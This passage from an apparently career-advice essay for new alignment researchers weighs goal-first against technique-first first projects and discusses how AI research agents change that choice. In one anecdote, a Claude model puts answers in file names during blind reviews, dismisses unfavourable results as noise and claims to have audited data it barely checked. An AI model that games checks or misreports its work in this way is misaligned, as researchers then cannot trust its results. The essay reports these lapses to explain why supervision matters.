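| Goal-first execution reaches 0.5 instead of 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Goal-first newcomer has only a 60% chance of picking an important problem | 0.43 | 0.38 |
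| Technique-first work has an importance of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the goal-first newcomer's problem has an importance of only 0.1 if they pick badly, while anyone who switches later always picks well. The second assumption is optimistic and favors the technique-first path. A mentor who supplies a good problem would remove most of the goal-first newcomer's disadvantage here.

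The last row describes someone who starts with a small experiment in an area that matters. If they never switch to a better problem, they lose much less than someone who starts on something trivial and never switches. In this example, improving the first project from trivial to moderately important changes the answer far more than two more years of work.

This calculation omits several things. People who switch topic probably execute less well for a while, and goal-first newcomers may give up on the problem or leave the field, as Alice did in Wentworth's story. Some technique-first researchers will switch after three years instead of six months. Somebody else might have done the same work anyway.

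Multiplying execution by importance may also overstate the value of beginners' work on hard problems. A badly run experiment on an important question gets a small positive score, but it could be worth nothing or mislead people who rely on it. A newcomer with an execution score of 0.1 may produce no usable result in six months.

### How short timelines affect the choice

In the worked example, T is the number of months a person's research counts. Someone who expects AI systems to take over most alignment research in three years could set T to 36.

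In this example, a short horizon settles the matter in favour of important problems only if T is less than about eight months, because the technique-first newcomer then can't catch up even if they are certain to switch. Beyond three years, the horizon makes little difference, as the break-even chance of switching falls only from 0.66 over three years to 0.63 over an unlimited career. Someone who expects to have three years and someone who expects to have thirty should therefore make nearly the same choice, as long as their skills remain equally useful.

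For MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Interviewees expected their organisations to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important.

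Suppose AI tools raise the goal-first newcomer's execution to 0.6 from month 25 onwards. The technique-first newcomer then has an advantage in execution for only 18 months. Over 36 months, the break-even chance of switching rises from 0.66 to 0.80.

According to the interviews, a newcomer who needs a job soon will face a strong current preference for "iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Teichman told a reader that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up. Basing a whole career plan on the new predictions would therefore be risky, but they are a good reason not to spend years improving only at execution.

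### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents can already do some of the work that technique-first mentors give to beginners. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for ways to fix ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and tested it on three to five public benchmarks. It then tried again, using what all five had learned. The top-scoring method beat the untreated model for all ten failures on a separate benchmark the agents never saw.

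In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the best agent method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

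In a part of the study that matters more for choosing a first project, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so starting from a person's idea for a method added little.

This is bad news for someone starting from a technical idea like "What if we used steering against sycophancy?" The agents used steering to produce cleaner training examples for the sycophancy problem. Running five agents for 48 hours cost less than $1,000 in model fees, at roughly $4 an hour each, excluding the GPUs. One human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours, at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

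These results apply only to failures that already have benchmarks. The paper's title makes this clearer than the title of Anthropic's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Somebody still has to notice a new failure and find a way to measure it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from an earlier experiment. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

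One of the agents' best ideas gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training, so high scores in the experiment didn't guarantee a useful method. The researchers now think designing good measurements is becoming the main bottleneck, rather than having and executing ideas. They want to give agents well-specified problems so that people can spend more time on vague, risky ones.

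*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle vaguer questions. It took the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, one on language model personas and the other on detecting changes in a model's data. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate allowance of GPU time to produce a paper. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

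The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand hadn't expected. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the human researchers' own, and dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviews criticised the basic design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again.

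A beginner could easily give up too early in the same way. But the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues were planning to test them.

Together, these studies suggest that agents help most with execution, the skill that technique-first newcomers are trying to build. Agents could also let goal-first newcomers attempt projects they couldn't have carried out alone. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), about 37% of the 331 Microsoft software developers surveyed described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach.

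Suppose agents bring both newcomers in the worked example to an execution of 0.6 after six months. The technique-first newcomer then produces less over 12 months, 3.78 compared with the other newcomer's 4.2, even if p is 1, because they spent the first six months on something less important and gained no lasting advantage.

If the technique-first newcomer is certain to switch, the loss is always 0.42, or about three weeks of later work. The loss grows quickly as switching becomes less certain. With a 70% chance of switching, they produce about 13.3 over three years, compared with 18.6 for the goal-first newcomer. Moving on from a trivial project therefore matters much more when execution is easy, but a short period of practice still loses little output.

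### Learning to judge what agents produce

The calculation changes again if people need hands-on practice to use agents well. Suppose agents produce 1 unit of work a month for each newcomer, but 60% of it is sound when a technique-first newcomer supervises and only 40% when a goal-first one does. Their useful execution is then back to 0.6 and 0.4, and the break-even chances are the same as in the original example.

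Kane's experience as a fellow shows why supervision matters. He usually ran two experiments at once, with a separate copy of Claude working on each. When he tried four, all of them had critical logical flaws because he couldn't keep enough of the details in his head to supervise them properly.

Some of the mistakes would be easy to miss in a summary. Kane asked Claude to set up blind reviews, in which another copy of the model would guess what behaviour a dataset contained, but Claude often put the answer in the file name. It also treated unfavourable results as noise and claimed to have audited data it had barely checked. Kane was using Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But a newcomer who has never designed a blind test may not know what to look for.

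Similarly, the people MATS Research interviewed had noticed that experienced software engineers recognised badly designed code and told the AI how to fix it, while junior ones often accepted it and built systems that somebody later had to rewrite. In alignment, such mistakes could be harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

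Newcomers may also get less practice because supervisors need them less. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says he used to explore a new idea by putting something together himself or asking a student to run a short test. He can now do this with a coding agent and a few days of GPU time. In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani (2026) says he got almost all of his taste in software from thousands of repetitions of routine work. Now that agents do that work, he thinks junior developers have to seek out taste deliberately.

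Using AI can hinder or help learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In a second experiment it describes, access to an assistant raised people's scores on a test they took without it, and most of the gain remained a week later.

In both experiments, people who used AI to understand the material tended to learn more than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so the first group may also have been more motivated. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar problem in its logic puzzle experiment. Participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, but weaker participants may have been more likely to ask.

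*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Users who showed signs of using AI in place of practice tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. None of these studies tested whether people could spot a flawed alignment experiment, but they give newcomers some reason to do part of the work themselves.

Whether newcomers start from a goal or a technique, they can write the first experiment by hand, or ask an agent to explain each choice before running it. One advantage of small technique-first projects is that some have a known answer. Someone who reproduces a published steering result by hand, then gives an agent the same task, can compare the two results and look for the cause of any difference. On an open question, they may not notice that the agent has made a mistake.

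Kane also learned from his mentors, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who encouraged fellows to find their own ideas. He and the others in the stream spent about five of the 12 weeks running small experiments before choosing a project, while most teams seemed to spend two weeks at most. Every Thursday, Kane and his teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments, and he sometimes found he had spent a full day on one that could never have worked. He mildly regrets not keeping a log of his mistakes, because he repeated some of them and had to rerun otherwise good experiments.
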